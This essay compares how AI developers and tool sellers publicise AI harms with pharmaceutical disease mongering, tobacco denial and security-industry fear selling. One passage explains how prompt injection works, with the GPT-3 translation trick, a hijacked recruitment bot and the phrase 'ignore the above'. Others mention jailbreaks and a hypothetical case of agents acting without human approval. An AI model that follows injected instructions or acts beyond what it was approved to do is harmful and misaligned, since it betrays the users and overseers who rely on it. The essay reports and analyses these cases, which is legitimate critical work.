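The hardest danger to check is that AI will one day destroy humanity. Kayser-Bril, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives promote this fear so that regulators will neglect present harms. On this account, the executives gain weaker regulation and a reputation as the only people who can control what they have built, but they don't sell a remedy for the danger.

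Part of the evidence is a change in how officials described the risks of AI. Kayser-Bril points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed such risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter warning of extinction from AI. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the letter's words in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

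This shows that the warnings reached people in power, but not that they caused the change in policy, since AI had also improved enormously in the meantime. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still addresses present harms. It regulates AI that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit, and requires labels on deepfakes. It also includes duties for developers of powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not, so if the executives wanted to divert attention from themselves, they had not succeeded by then.

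Kayser-Bril also doubts the executives' sincerity. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in the development of new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused development themselves. That looks hypocritical, though a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind without making anyone safer. Kayser-Bril thinks it unlikely that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, as tobacco companies did to cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

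Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If "safe" means only that AI does nothing visibly wrong, a system that quietly discriminates can pass as safe. A job applicant rejected by an AI system because of race may never learn the reason, and so can't complain. Deepak P. wants developers to reveal their systems' code, data and goals, and to explain individual decisions, and says debates about AI safety have hardly mentioned any of this.

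Deepak P. also sees signs that this idea of safety influenced the AI Act. The 2021 draft was mostly about the safety of people, while a press release about the 2023 agreement referred to ensuring that AI "is safe". But the same sentence also mentions fundamental rights and democracy, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers had forgotten them.

One reply to the charge of distraction is that AI companies did not invent the fear. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, more than 60 years before OpenAI was founded. The idea should therefore be judged on its merits, whoever repeats it. Its age doesn't settle why executives took it up in 2023, however. Restless legs syndrome had also been described decades before GSK began to advertise it.

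Many of the people who hold this view also have no AI to sell. A non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the May 2023 letter, and hundreds of academics signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Academics can gain attention and grants from a frightening idea, as Payer said of medical researchers, but it is hard to see how Hinton's warnings served Google.

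A third reply is that developers have lobbied against rules as well as asking for them. OpenAI lobbied to soften the AI Act during negotiations. In 2024 it opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. That opposition is hard to explain if the warnings were meant to bring in rules that only big companies could afford. It fits better with Kayser-Bril's theory, since a company that talks about catastrophe only as a distraction would not want a law about it. But a company could also fear a catastrophe and think the bill a bad way to prevent one, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after securing amendments, told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two companies best known for warning about AI therefore disagreed about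 the bill, which is some evidence against a common industry strategy.

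## Where does the comparison with drug companies break down?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models that can break into computer networks, and they also sell protection against break-ins. Nielsen's *The AI Security Shakedown* compares this kind of business to a mafia protection racket. GlaxoSmithKline, by contrast, did not cause restless legs syndrome before selling ropinirole to treat it. But the drug later made many patients' symptoms worse, and doctors often responded by prescribing more of it.

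### Drugs for conditions that drugs cause

Opioid painkillers often cause constipation. During the 2016 Super Bowl, AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo ran an advertisement about "opioid-induced constipation" that did not mention Movantik, their drug for it. The Los Angeles Times' *What that Super Bowl constipation ad didn't tell you* (2016) reports that the advertisement sent viewers to a website with a link to the drug, and traffic to the site rose by 400%. A Vermont police chief said the companies should be warning people about addiction instead. Patient groups replied that the constipation can be bad enough to make people give up painkillers and live in pain. Four such groups had put their names on the advertisement, and all had received money from AstraZeneca.

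Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, also sold a remedy for the constipation that opioids cause. In October 2017 it joined the Japanese company Shionogi in launching Symproic, a pill for that condition. Shionogi (2017) reported two trials in which 48% and 53% of patients responded to the pill, compared with 35% and 34% on a placebo. At those rates, doctors would have to treat five to eight people for one extra person to respond. Patients should stop taking Symproic if they stop taking opioids, so Purdue could sell it to them only while they stayed on opioids.

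Companies can also exaggerate a condition that drugs cause. Antipsychotics and certain other medicines can cause tardive dyskinesia, a condition in which people make involuntary movements, often of the face or hands. The movements can be permanent, and in severe cases they make it hard to walk, swallow or breathe. In 2017 American regulators approved the first two drugs for the condition, Ingrezza and Austedo. Teva, which makes Austedo, has also sold the antipsychotic Uzedy since 2023, with a warning that it may cause tardive dyskinesia. Teva (2023) promoted research on both products in one press release. Fierce Pharma's *Teva CEO touts 'defining strength' of innovative drugs* describes Austedo as the company's top-selling medicine.

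In Austedo's *Tardive Dyskinesia (TD)*, Teva advises doctors to check for the condition at every visit, because about 85% of cases are undiagnosed or misdiagnosed. It adds that as many as one in five people on newer antipsychotics have it. *Living with tardive dyskinesia* (Citrome, 2026) summarises a 2017 analysis of earlier studies that found a matching rate of 21%. But among people who had never taken the older antipsychotics, the rate in that analysis was only 7%, or about one in 14.

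Citrome also found that the two companies that make the drugs had conducted or sponsored all but three of the studies on how tardive dyskinesia affects people's lives. The companies' work seems to include a 2021 panel of seven experts, who recommended that doctors stop calling any case "mild" because even slight movements can cause anxiety or trouble with eating and speaking. Doctors who take that advice will find it harder to tell a patient that treatment isn't worthwhile.

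The three independent studies had mixed results. In a 1982 study of 70 patients with tardive dyskinesia, 23 were aware of their movements and 16 were distressed by them. A study of 903 people with schizophrenia in Singapore found no significant link between tardive dyskinesia alone and quality of life, but it estimated quality of life from a scale of psychiatric symptoms, which could easily miss the embarrassment of a twitching face. In a 2022 survey, patients ranked this type of side effect among the hardest to tolerate. The panel may be right that "mild" is misleading, but most of the evidence comes from companies that would gain if doctors stopped using the word.

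Harvard Health's *Got side effects?* points out that an advertisement for Ingrezza didn't tell viewers which medicines cause tardive dyskinesia, the condition the drug treats, or that taking less of those medicines may reduce the symptoms. The advertisement also omitted the drug's price, about $8,700 a month. In a key study, only 24% of patients had minimal or no symptoms after six weeks on Ingrezza.

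Someone who develops tardive dyskinesia can ask a doctor about stopping the drug that caused it, but a hospital that fears AI-assisted hackers can't make them stop using AI. The developer selling protection may also have little to do with the attacks, since criminals use cheap open models too. Similarly, Uzedy reached the market six years after Austedo, so it can't have caused most of the cases that Austedo treats. Nielsen's comparison with the mafia is fair only to the extent that a developer's own models make attacks easier, and nobody seems to have measured that.

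### Project Tango

Purdue also considered selling treatment for opioid addiction, in a plan it called Project Tango. The details come from an amended complaint by the Massachusetts Attorney General, who sued the company in 2018. Its claims are allegations rather than court findings, but it quotes Purdue's internal papers at length.

According to the complaint, the project team in September 2014 included Kathe Sackler, a member of the family that controlled Purdue. The team's papers described opioids and addiction as "naturally linked" and proposed that Purdue become "an end-to-end pain provider". One slide showed a dark hole labelled "Pain treatment", with "Opioid addiction treatment" at the bottom. The team called people with addictions "an attractive market". In February 2015, staff presented the board with a plan for a joint venture to sell Suboxone, an addiction drug, and noted that 40–60%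 of patients would relapse and need it again. The project ended the next month.

Purdue kept looking at similar businesses. In 2016 its staff estimated that Narcan, which reverses overdoses, could bring in $24 million in net sales. That December, members of the Sackler family discussed buying a company that treated addiction with implanted drug pumps.

Purdue Pharma (2019) accused the attorney general of misrepresenting ordinary "due diligence" on a drug that was already on the market, and said it had never made the acquisition. Its response disputes the attorney general's interpretation of the plan but confirms that Purdue considered the business.

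Project Tango was not disease mongering, because opioid addiction was real and so many people with it needed treatment that nobody had to stretch its definition to find customers. But a company that sells both opioids and addiction treatment has less reason to prevent addiction. An AI developer that sells security products has a similar conflict of interest when it decides how much to spend on stopping criminals from misusing its models, even if its warnings about that misuse are accurate.

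### Harms named by people with nothing to sell

BetterUp helped coin "workslop" and sells coaching against it, but many AI harms were named by people with no remedy to offer. The programmer Simon Willison named one of the best known, prompt injection, in September 2022. In this attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI model has to process, and the model follows them instead of its original instructions.

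Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explains why prompt injection works. For example, a translation program joins its own instruction to the user's text and sends both to the model as one text. The model may then treat part of the user's text as a command. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3 would output a joke phrase if the sentence it was meant to translate contained an instruction to do so. Within days, people were using the trick on a recruitment company's Twitter bot, and one person got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president.

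Willison had no cure for prompt injection when he named it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. He also argued against an obvious product, a second AI model that looks for attacks, because an attacker can write instructions for that model too. At first he hoped that developers could separate instructions from other text, as programmers do to prevent a similar attack on databases, but by April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models. Willison accepts sponsorship for his blog, so he gains from having readers, but someone selling a remedy would probably not have told them that the problem might have no solution.

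The fear of losing control of AI, which Turing raised in 1951, also began outside the companies that now warn about it. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked a panel to respond to such concerns. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusion, which was sceptical of a large-scale loss of control and attributed the "radical views" to futurists and science-fiction authors. Those authors may have wanted to sell books, but they had no AI models or safety products to sell.

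This differs less from medicine than it seems to, because drug companies often don't name the conditions they promote. Karl Ekbom described restless legs in the 1940s. Faurbye and others introduced the term "tardive dyskinesia" in 1964, more than 50 years before the first drugs for it were approved, according to *From assessment to intervention*, a paper on treating the condition. Drug companies could still publicise both conditions and argue for counting more people as having them. Similarly, Willison's lack of a motive in 2022 wouldn't stop a security company that now sells products against prompt injection from inflating the threat, for example by counting every email that contains the words "ignore the above" as an attack.

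### Matters of fact and matters of degree

Anyone with access to GPT-3 could repeat Goodside's test and see whether it worked, and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. There is no similar test for whether a person's restless legs are bad enough to count as a disorder.

But a successful test shows only that a failure can happen, not how often attackers exploit it or how much damage they do. Estimates of frequency and damage depend on what researchers count. Workslop and emotional reliance on chatbots are matters of degree, so even identifying a case depends on where researchers set the threshold.

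Tardive dyskinesia involves visible movements, yet estimates of how common it is vary widely. Citrome describes a study of 7,985 American veterans on antipsychotics, 4.2% of whom had been diagnosed with possible tardive dyskinesia. In a later study, clinicians looked for the condition in 739 psychiatric outpatients and found possible cases in 27.6%. Doctors probably missed some cases, but the studies covered different patients, so the gap doesn't prove that they missed most of them. It is unclear how many of the additional cases needed treatment. Of the 204 patients with possible tardive dyskinesia in the second study, only 110 were aware of it.

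How easily a seller's claim can be checked depends more on the kind of claim than on whether it concerns medicine or AI. A claim that a failure exists may be easy to check, but a claim that the failure is common or serious can be as hard to verify as the figures for restless legs.

### Are expert buyers safer?

Many customers for AI protection are companies with their own technical staff, who should be harder to frighten than a patient watching television, and there is some evidence that they are. CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown* quotes an adviser, Dan Lohrmann, who says most corporate security chiefs seem not to care which developer has the better model for finding flaws. He says they are more concerned about a surge in attacks and the need to install updates faster. Security experts told Axios in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against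 AI-powered hacks* (2026) that defenders don't need the most advanced models.

Technical staff can try a product on their own network before buying it, but they have a much harder time finding out how likely an attack is, because much of the information comes from companies that sell protection. They may also have personal reasons to buy too much. A security chief who turns down a product may lose their job if the company is then hacked, whereas few people will notice an unnecessary subscription.

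Medicine gives another reason for doubt, since patients usually need a doctor's prescription and doctors are experts too. The Massachusetts complaint alleges that Purdue's sales staff visited prescribers and pharmacists in the state more than 150,000 times after May 2007. At an average of more than $200 each, the visits would have cost over $30 million. Purdue's opioid revenue in Massachusetts in that time was more than $500 million. The complaint does not establish how much of that revenue came from the visits, but a company is unlikely to keep paying for visits that doctors ignore. Purdue's staff also planned to target nurse practitioners and physician's assistants, the prescribers with the least training, in 2016.

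Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Frenemies at the Frontier* reports that the most successful security companies stopped saying that they sell security and started saying that they secure AI. It attributes part of the industry's growth in revenue and market value to AI and the need to secure it. That growth could mean that expert buyers fell for a slogan, or that they had installed a lot of AI and needed to protect it.

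Smaller companies are in a weaker position. Many have no security specialist, and Axios reports that cost and changing restrictions put the most advanced American models largely beyond their reach. A small firm told that it needs AI to defend itself against AI may depend on the seller almost as much as a patient does.

### Harms that change within months

Researchers had plenty of time to check the figures for restless legs syndrome. The condition hardly changed in 20 years, so a later estimate was still a fair check on an earlier one.

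AI harms change much faster than diseases do. Within weeks, Pangram had retired the version of its AI detector that researchers tested. A seller can therefore dismiss an unfavourable study as out of date, sometimes correctly. It can also keep citing a frightening statistic about a model that few people still use.

A harm can also become more serious while its name stays the same. When Willison named prompt injection, the likely result was an embarrassing message from a bot. The same weakness matters more in an AI agent that reads a company's email and can act on it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told potential investors that AI systems were becoming able to take "consequential actions with less human oversight".

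Some warnings are about models that don't exist yet. In September 2026, according to Ortutay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away. Nobody can show that the warning was wrong until September 2027, and by then his company will have spent a year selling models and protection. But if he is right, waiting until then to prepare would be reckless.

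Health officials face this problem in epidemics, when they have to act before they know how far a disease will spread. It is much less of a problem for restless legs or high cholesterol. This difference weakens the comparison with disease mongering the most, because critics of drug companies could usually wait for better evidence.

### When a company would prefer silence

A drug company gains when people worry about the disease it treats, but worry about AI harms may lead to lost sales or new rules for an AI developer. When the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company switched off both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials were reacting partly to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,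 and to fears of unauthorised Chinese access. But Anthropic's own publicity may have contributed to the government's concern. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said the government had largely left AI companies alone until the release of Mythos.

Tobacco companies offer a different comparison. Yampolskiy recalls that for years their representatives assured the public that cigarettes were safe and not addictive. He argues that AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because their income and reputations depend on the freedom to build AI. He also reports that senior researchers contacted him and a colleague about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried it could affect the field's funding.

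AI developers show signs of this behaviour, but the evidence is much weaker than for tobacco. After the June order, Anthropic played down the weakness in its safeguards that had alarmed officials. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* quotes the company as calling it a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) and objecting to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic may have been right about how serious the weakness was, but two months earlier it had publicised the dangers of Mythos at length, when doing so also advertised the model's abilities.

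OpenAI's figures on distressed users are another example, because they left out how common bad responses were in real conversations, though OpenAI raised the subject voluntarily.

Developers also publish reports about criminals who misuse their models. Forrester lists several benefits of publishing them, including a stronger brand and a chance to show lawmakers that the company can regulate itself. These reports make the developer look vigilant. A developer has less to gain by reporting that its model gives dangerous advice to ordinary customers, so the harms it publicises may not be the most important ones.

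American law requires companies to tell potential investors about business risks before selling shares to the public. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of them out of more than 250. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that safety incidents could bring in regulators and damage its reputation, which supports the idea that it has something to lose from bad news.

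Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Such filings exist to inform investors, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding anything from the public. The filing's length is weak evidence of candour, though, because listing a risk helps protect a company if shareholders later sue.

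Purdue shows how a company might follow both models at once. The Massachusetts complaint quotes a Purdue guide that told patients opioids give relief, "not a 'high'", when taken as directed. It alleges that the company publicly denied the link between opioids and addiction for decades, while Project Tango's papers described that link plainly. Purdue replied that its opioids' official label carried a prominent warning about addiction. The public learned about Project Tango only because a state sued and obtained the papers. If AI developers were concealing something similar, outsiders might not know, so the lack of such documents is only mildly reassuring.

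### Fear in the security industry

Computer security companies have relied on fear for so long that the trade has an abbreviation for it, FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. They seldom need to invent a threat or widen its definition, because criminals do break into networks. They only have to exaggerate how urgent the threat is or how much the customer needs a particular product.

In *Weaponized Intelligence*, the security company Palo Alto Networks argues that warning signs of an attack can get lost when a customer uses many separate tools, and that the speed of AI will make this "untenable". It concludes that consolidating the tools is "a prerequisite". Putting the data in one place may well help defenders react faster. But Palo Alto Networks sells products that do this, and its argument doesn't show that a customer with well-run separate tools would be less safe.

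AI developers now make similar appeals. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which relays an Axios report, the letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare and singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. All four named companies sell security products or services. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw AI-driven attacks rise that autumn, which suggests that the warning was not only a sales pitch.

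Buyers of security have trouble learning from experience whether a product works. If a company pays for protection and suffers no break-in, the product may have worked, or nobody may have attacked. People who take a pill for slightly raised cholesterol have the same problem, since most of them would not have had heart trouble anyway.

### Which model fits which company?

| Model | How the company treats the harm | Where it fits best |
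|---|---|---|
| Disease mongering | Defines it broadly, so that more people seem to need the remedy | Tool sellers that define and count a harm themselves, such as BetterUp |
| Tobacco | Denies it or plays it down | Developers, when the harm is a fault in their own product |
| Security industry | Exaggerates the urgency of a real threat, or the need for a particular product | Security companies, and developers when they sell protection against hacking |

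A company can move between rows depending on what it is selling. Anthropic's warnings about hacking in April 2026 were closest to the security industry's, except that Anthropic turned most customers away. Its response to the government in June was closer to the tobacco model. GPTZero doesn't fit any of the three well. It sold a remedy and used alarming language, but outside researchers confirmed that fabricated citations were spreading.

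## Which safeguards from medicine could be used for AI?

Medicine's safeguards against disease mongering have a disappointing record. Many medical organisations break their own rules on conflicts of interest, and publishing what companies pay doctors has hardly changed what doctors prescribe. Banning gifts seems to work better. AI has a rough counterpart to most of these safeguards, usually with an extra weakness.

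### Rules on who may sit on a panel

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, said that groups writing treatment guidelines should generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. They should also refuse direct funding from companies that sell medical products. The National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines* allows exceptions when a panel badly needs a conflicted expert, but the group must then:

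- advertise for experts without conflicts first
- appoint a chair without a conflict
- keep conflicted members to a distinct minority, such as 25–30%
- exclude anyone who promotes an affected product or sits on its maker's board
- keep conflicted members from discussing, drafting or voting on the recommendations concerned
- publish the members' conflicts.

The committee behind these rules found no systematic studies of whether panel members' ties change what guidelines recommend, so it relied on its own judgement and on evidence from related fields. For example, 94% of review articles by people affiliated with the tobacco industry concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless, compared with 13% of other reviews. Panel members also can't be relied on to notice their own bias. In a survey of people who wrote guidelines, 7% thought their own industry ties had influenced their recommendations,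 but 19% thought their co-authors' ties had.

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) says that members of guideline panels should sell any investments the guideline could affect and explain to colleagues how each conflict might influence their work. It describes a guideline on severe sepsis whose main funder, Eli Lilly, sold a drug for the condition. Many experts thought the panel had undervalued studies of standard treatments and failed to address concerns about the drug's side effects. Lilly and the panel maintained that the recommendations were based on high-quality trials.

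Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, checked whether organisations had followed the 2011 rules. Of 46 organisations that published at least five guidelines in 2018–2019, 36 had a public policy on conflicts. Only one policy met all seven standards the researchers looked for, and 31 met four or fewer. Sixteen organisations had promised to keep conflicted members in a minority, but 12 broke that promise in at least one of the five guidelines examined. Ten of the 15 that prohibited conflicted chairs had appointed one.

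A single lapse across five guidelines was enough for an organisation to be counted, so some of these organisations may usually follow their rules. But the researchers saw only the conflicts that members had declared, so they may have missed others. Nobody knows how much the 2011 rules would improve guidelines if everyone followed them.

### What if the sellers know the most?

Excluding people with conflicts of interest from a panel may also exclude the best experts. The Institute of Medicine accepted that some experts may have no substitute, and its solution was to let them advise the panel and review its drafts without becoming members. The American College of Chest Physicians tried giving final responsibility for rating the evidence to specialists in research methods who had no conflicts, while still letting doctors with conflicts help write the recommendations.

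Experts can also be biased when no company pays them. The Institute cites a review that found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to consider it appropriate in more situations than doctors who don't. Panels drawn from several professions generally made more cautious recommendations than panels from one. Cautious recommendations aren't always right, but these findings support Moynihan and Henry's proposal to have a much wider group of people define diseases.

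The objection is stronger for AI because developers know things about their models that outsiders can't find out, and security companies see attacks that victims don't disclose. But the advisory role can work here too. A security company helped Britain's AI Security Institute build its Zero Energy simulation, and the institute published the results.

### Who writes the lists of AI risks?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the best-known list of security risks in applications built on language models. Volunteers write it, and many of them work for technology companies. Steve Wilson, who started the project in 2023, was then chief product officer of Contrast Security, which sells software for protecting applications. The project also accepts sponsorship from companies, including some that sell protection for AI. The Institute of Medicine's rules would bar someone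 with a comparable conflict of interest from chairing a medical panel.

A count of how many OWASP contributors sell a remedy for something on the list would be useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Their conflicts of interest don't make the list wrong. Anyone can demonstrate prompt injection, its first entry, and Willison had no remedy to offer when he named it. The conflicts matter more when contributors decide how broadly to define a risk or how high to rank it.

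MLCommons, an industry consortium whose founding members included Google, Intel and Nvidia, has a different conflict of interest. It publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that grades AI models on how safely they respond to hazardous requests. A developer gains from a narrow definition of an unsafe answer because its model then gets a better grade. When MLCommons launched the benchmark in 2024, its president, Peter Mattson, was a Google engineer. Academics also helped develop the benchmark.

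The closest AI counterpart to the mixed panel that Moynihan and Henry want is a volunteer group that classified the harms AI has caused. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, observe that existing lists tend to reflect "the goals and biases of their creators". More than 25 people answered an open call to help write a new list. They included academics, an employee of Volkswagen and an official from India's telecommunications department, all taking part in a personal capacity.

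The group started from a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and sorted the harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. Members then classified the same incidents separately, compared their answers, and revised the definitions where they disagreed, which is more care than most sellers of AI remedies take with their definitions.

Even a mixed group has to decide what to leave out. This one deliberately covered only near-term and documented harms, so a reader worried about a future catastrophe would find the list incomplete. Volunteers may also share an outlook, since people who care little about AI harms are unlikely to volunteer to classify them. No company or regulator is required to use the list.

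### Publishing payments to doctors

Since 2013, the American government's Open Payments database has recorded companies' payments to doctors, which makes it much easier to catch people who hide their conflicts of interest. Lexchin describes a study of 270 American doctors who wrote guidelines published in 2020. About 37% of them declared no financial conflict although companies had paid them.

It is less clear that the Open Payments database changes anyone's behaviour. Between 2014 and 2018 the share of doctors who received payments fell, but those receiving more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more. Lexchin found no good evidence that the database had changed what doctors prescribe.

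In 2021 the government extended the database to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with doctors, whose payments from drug companies were already public. If publicity made the newly included prescribers less loyal to the companies that paid them, they should have prescribed cheap generic drugs more often.

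| | Generic share before 2021 | Generic share from 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly covered prescribers | 85.00% | 87.27% | +2.27 points |
| Doctors | 82.68% | 85.26% | +2.58 points |

In these raw figures, the doctors improved slightly more. After allowing for the two groups' earlier trends and other differences, the researchers estimated that the change in the law raised the newly covered group's share of generic prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or about two in every 1,000 prescriptions. They considered this effect probably too small to matter. They note that earlier studies linked the original 2013 law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain drugs and regions.

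Disclosure can even make things worse. Lexchin describes experiments suggesting that advisers who declare a conflict may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, or feel that disclosing it entitles them to be biased. Listeners may also trust a speaker more for disclosing a conflict. At medical conferences, slides declaring speakers' conflicts stay on screen for a median of two seconds.

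Restrictions have a somewhat better record than disclosure. According to *From symbolism to substance*, an article on state laws that preceded the national database, one study found that banning gifts slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone. When an Australian clinic limited visits from sales representatives, its doctors prescribed more generics three and nine months later, but this was a single practice with seven part-time doctors.

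AI research relies on authors to disclose competing interests. Journals commonly ask for this, and so does NeurIPS, but there seems to be no public register of what AI companies pay researchers. Many influential claims about AI harms also reach the public through company reports and surveys that no journal has reviewed. Disclosure did little to stop the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, because readers who noticed Safe Security's name still had to work out that the method was faulty.

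### A checklist for changing a definition

Rules about conflicts try to choose better people to define a disease. A checklist instead asks whoever is defining it to show their evidence. Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, wrote one for medical panels. The 13 authors included Allen Frances, the critic of specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject. Their eight items, which Sanders, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset*, reproduce in full, amount to these questions:

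1. How does the new definition differ from the old one?
2. How many more or fewer people will have the disease?
3. Why is the panel considering a change now?
4. Does the new definition predict important outcomes better than the old one?
5. Will different doctors, or the same doctor on another day, reach the same diagnosis?
6. How much will the people whose diagnosis changes benefit?
7. How much will they be harmed?
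8. Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

Sanders and colleagues applied the checklist to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The old definition required some symptoms to have caused impairment before the age of seven. The 2013 edition of the DSM raised the age limit to 12 and required only that several symptoms had appeared before then, whether or not they had caused impairment by that age.

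The panel predicted a negligible rise in the number of children who would qualify, based on one study of 2,322 British twins. In that study, 66 children met the study's criteria with symptoms before age seven, and raising the age limit added two more, an increase of 0.1 percentage points. But the panel also dropped the requirement for early impairment, and the study hadn't tested the effect of that. The panel had no evidence on how many more children would qualify as a result, or on whether the newly diagnosed would be better off.

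The checklist exposed a gap that a search for conflicts of interest would have missed. But two of the four people who applied it had helped write it, so this isn't independent proof of its value. Doust and colleagues called for other groups to test it. A panel can also leave the checklist's questions unanswered.

Most of the items would apply to a newly named AI harm. BetterUp could have reported how many workers met a strict definition of workslop as well as a loose one, and whether two people would agree that the same document qualified. The second item is the hardest, because public incident databases, such as the one Abercrombie and colleagues used, record harms but not how often people used AI without harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They also depend heavily on media reports, so a rise in entries may reflect only a rise in press interest. Abercrombie and colleagues add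 that companies have little incentive to report their own failures where no law requires it.

### Rules on awareness advertising

American rules are much more lenient for advertisements about a condition than for advertisements about a drug. The FDA calls an advertisement "help-seeking" if it describes a condition, such as high cholesterol or erectile dysfunction, without recommending a particular drug. These advertisements don't have to list side effects because they don't describe a drug.

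The US government has recently concentrated on advertisements that do name a drug. Since 1997, television commercials have been able to leave out much of the risk information if they tell viewers where to find it, for instance on a website. The US health department, HHS, calls this a loophole and blames it for a sharp increase in drug advertising. In September 2025, HHS announced that it would close the loophole.

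Under a proposed FDA rule, drug commercials would have to include a summary of all side effects, the reasons not to take the drug, and how well it works (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*, 2026). Levy and Wasserstein (*Coming Soon*, 2026) think this could amount to a ban, because the commercials would become too long to afford. The government scheduled the proposed rule for publication in December 2026, so it is not yet in force.

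The campaign group Public Citizen doesn't think tighter rules are enough, and in July 2026 it petitioned the FDA to ban all advertising of prescription drugs to consumers. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* describes the petition and notes that the United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that allow such advertising freely.

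A rule that covered only television would also leave out most drug advertising spending. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) puts drug companies' spending that year at $6.9 billion on television and $18.7 billion on digital advertising. If naming a drug on television becomes too expensive, companies may also run more advertisements that name only the condition, as GSK did for restless legs before it could sell ropinirole to treat it.

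Sellers of AI tools face no comparable duty to state risks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a false claim, as it did with Workado, but a company may advertise an AI detector without mentioning how often it wrongly flags human work as AI-generated. Lawmakers could apply the principle behind the drug rules and require any advertisement that quotes a detector's accuracy to also give this false positive rate. The requirement would not cover a company that publicises only the harm, without mentioning a detector.

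### Can governments do the checking?

AI's strongest safeguard is probably the government testing institute, because it measures the danger itself instead of examining who profits from it. But the history of medical guidelines suggests that political pressure could weaken such a body. In 1989 the US Congress gave a new health agency the job of developing guidelines. Its work on low back pain angered back surgeons, who lobbied against it, and in 1995 Congress nearly cut off the agency's funding. The agency survived but stopped writing guidelines. A later review by the research organisation RAND concluded that the quality of guidelines had suffered.

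The same could happen to an AI testing institute if it upset powerful companies. Britain's institute also depends on developers for access to models before release, and a developer that disliked its results could become less helpful. Its tests also can't show how many offices suffer from workslop.

### Questions for a buyer or a reporter

Most people who hear about a new AI harm can't test it or wait for a government to do so, but they can use the advice Woloshin and Schwartz gave journalists in 2006. The advice was to ask how a disease is defined, whether researchers applied the definition properly, and whether the people they studied resemble the general population, which patients at an insomnia clinic, for instance, do not.

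Woloshin and Schwartz doubted the large restless legs survey because it reported a 98% response rate, when 50–70% is typical. They suspected that the researchers had counted only people who agreed to take part. They also wanted reporters to state a patient's chance of improving with and without the drug. Their criticism of the coverage implies that reporters should also ask who funds the source.

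One of their clues does not work for AI. They doubted that a common and very bothersome disease could have gone unnoticed, but an AI harm can be both common and new, as fabricated references were.

An invented case from 2026 shows how the questions might apply. A company that sells software for supervising AI agents announces that 60% of businesses have suffered "ghost approvals", in which an agent does something that nobody approved. The company charges $20,000 a year for its product, which it says prevents 80% of them.

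| Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Who named the harm, and who paid for the figures? | The company that sells the remedy |
| What is the mildest case that counts? | Any action without specific approval, even if it was useful |
| Who was sampled? | 500 businesses that had signed up for the company's seminar on the dangers of agents |
| How many had a serious case? | 300 reported a ghost approval, 50 had to undo one, and five lost more than $10,000 |
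| How large is the benefit? | At best, serious cases fall from ten to two per 1,000 businesses a year |
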